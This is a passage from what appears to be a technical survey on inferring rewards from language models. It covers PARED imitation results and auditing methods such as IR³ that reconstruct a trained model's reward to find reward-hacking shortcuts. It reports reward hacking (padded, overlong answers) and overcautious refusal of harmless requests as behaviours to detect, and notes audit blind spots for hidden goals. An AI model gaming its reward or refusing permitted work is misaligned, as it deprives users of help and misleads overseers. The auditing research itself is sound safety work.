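| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with a frozen reward | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED with a frozen reward and no length feature | 83.7% |

PARED worked best when added to copying. With only 500 demonstrations, it still raised the figure from 57.9 per cent after fine-tuning to 65.5 per cent. Directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations contained useful information about how to combine the features.

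The frozen reward failed because the first discriminator had learned that longer answers were more likely to be demonstrations. Training against it increased the model's average answer from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own. Updating the discriminator during training, as guided cost learning does, kept the average near 648 tokens. Removing the length feature worked almost as well, and the large positive weights on length made this fix easy to find.

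It is less clear why PARED scores well. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the distance between its features and the demonstrations' features grew even though its answers did better with the judge, so closer imitation can't be the whole reason. When the learner was instead the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, PARED after fine-tuning reached 61.8 per cent, while maximising the two scores directly reached 75.9 per cent. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that a single judge may favour a certain style. The reward is also interpretable only down to its features, so a reader can see how much weight helpfulness has but not why the scoring model rates an answer as helpful.

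### Inferring a trained model's goal

An auditor who has a trained model but no access to the reward that trained it can treat the model as the demonstrator and infer the reward from its outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) did this for models trained by RLHF, using a maximum-margin method, and encountered the familiar problem that several rewards explain the same outputs.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use more evidence by comparing the model with its earlier version. RLHF usually penalises a model for moving away from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for a reward R satisfies

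π_after(y|x) = π_before(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y a whole answer and Z(x) the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R(x, y)/β = log(π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x)) + log Z(x).

Suppose a model refuses a harmless request 20 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent afterwards. Refusing has become three times as likely and answering half as likely, so the reward for refusing exceeds the reward for answering by β log 6, or about 1.8β. An auditor who doesn't know β can't recover the size of the difference. Z(x) is also unknown, so the rewards of responses to different prompts aren't comparable.

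Beigi and colleagues estimate R from samples alone by giving a network one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one. The network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest reward, and Z(x) cancels out of this comparison.

They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained new copies of the earlier model on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4 preferred the copies' answers to those of the original trained models 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. DPO reproduced the trained model slightly more closely, but it produces no separate reward to inspect.

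To inspect the reward model, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They look for features that add unusually much to the reward of answers already labelled as exploiting it. In models that wrote needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. After they retrained an overcautious model with a penalty on the features they had found, it refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 per cent, and still refused about 90 per cent of harmful ones.

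This is good evidence that the reconstruction captures what training changed, including unintended shortcuts, but much weaker evidence about what the model is trying to do. The rearranged formula gives a reward for any two models that assign every answer some probability, even if the second one changed through copying or by accident, so finding a reward that fits doesn't show that the model has a goal. The formula also cancels out any earlier tendency that training didn't change. If both versions flatter users equally often, flattery doesn't raise or lower the reconstructed reward, however strong the habit is.

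The results also depend on the prompts, because two models with different goals may give the same answers to every prompt the auditor tries, and the method would then assign them the same reward. The search for shortcuts relies on about 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it is of limited use against kinds of exploitation nobody has anticipated, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses some of this uncertainty with Bayesian inference. It keeps a distribution over possible rewards, narrows it with successive rounds of evidence, and flags prompts that differ too much from that evidence for the inferred reward to be trusted. Training a model on the resulting reward reduced toxic output about as much as training on the true reward. The flags show an auditor where to collect more evidence, but a model could still behave unexpectedly on a prompt that isn't flagged.
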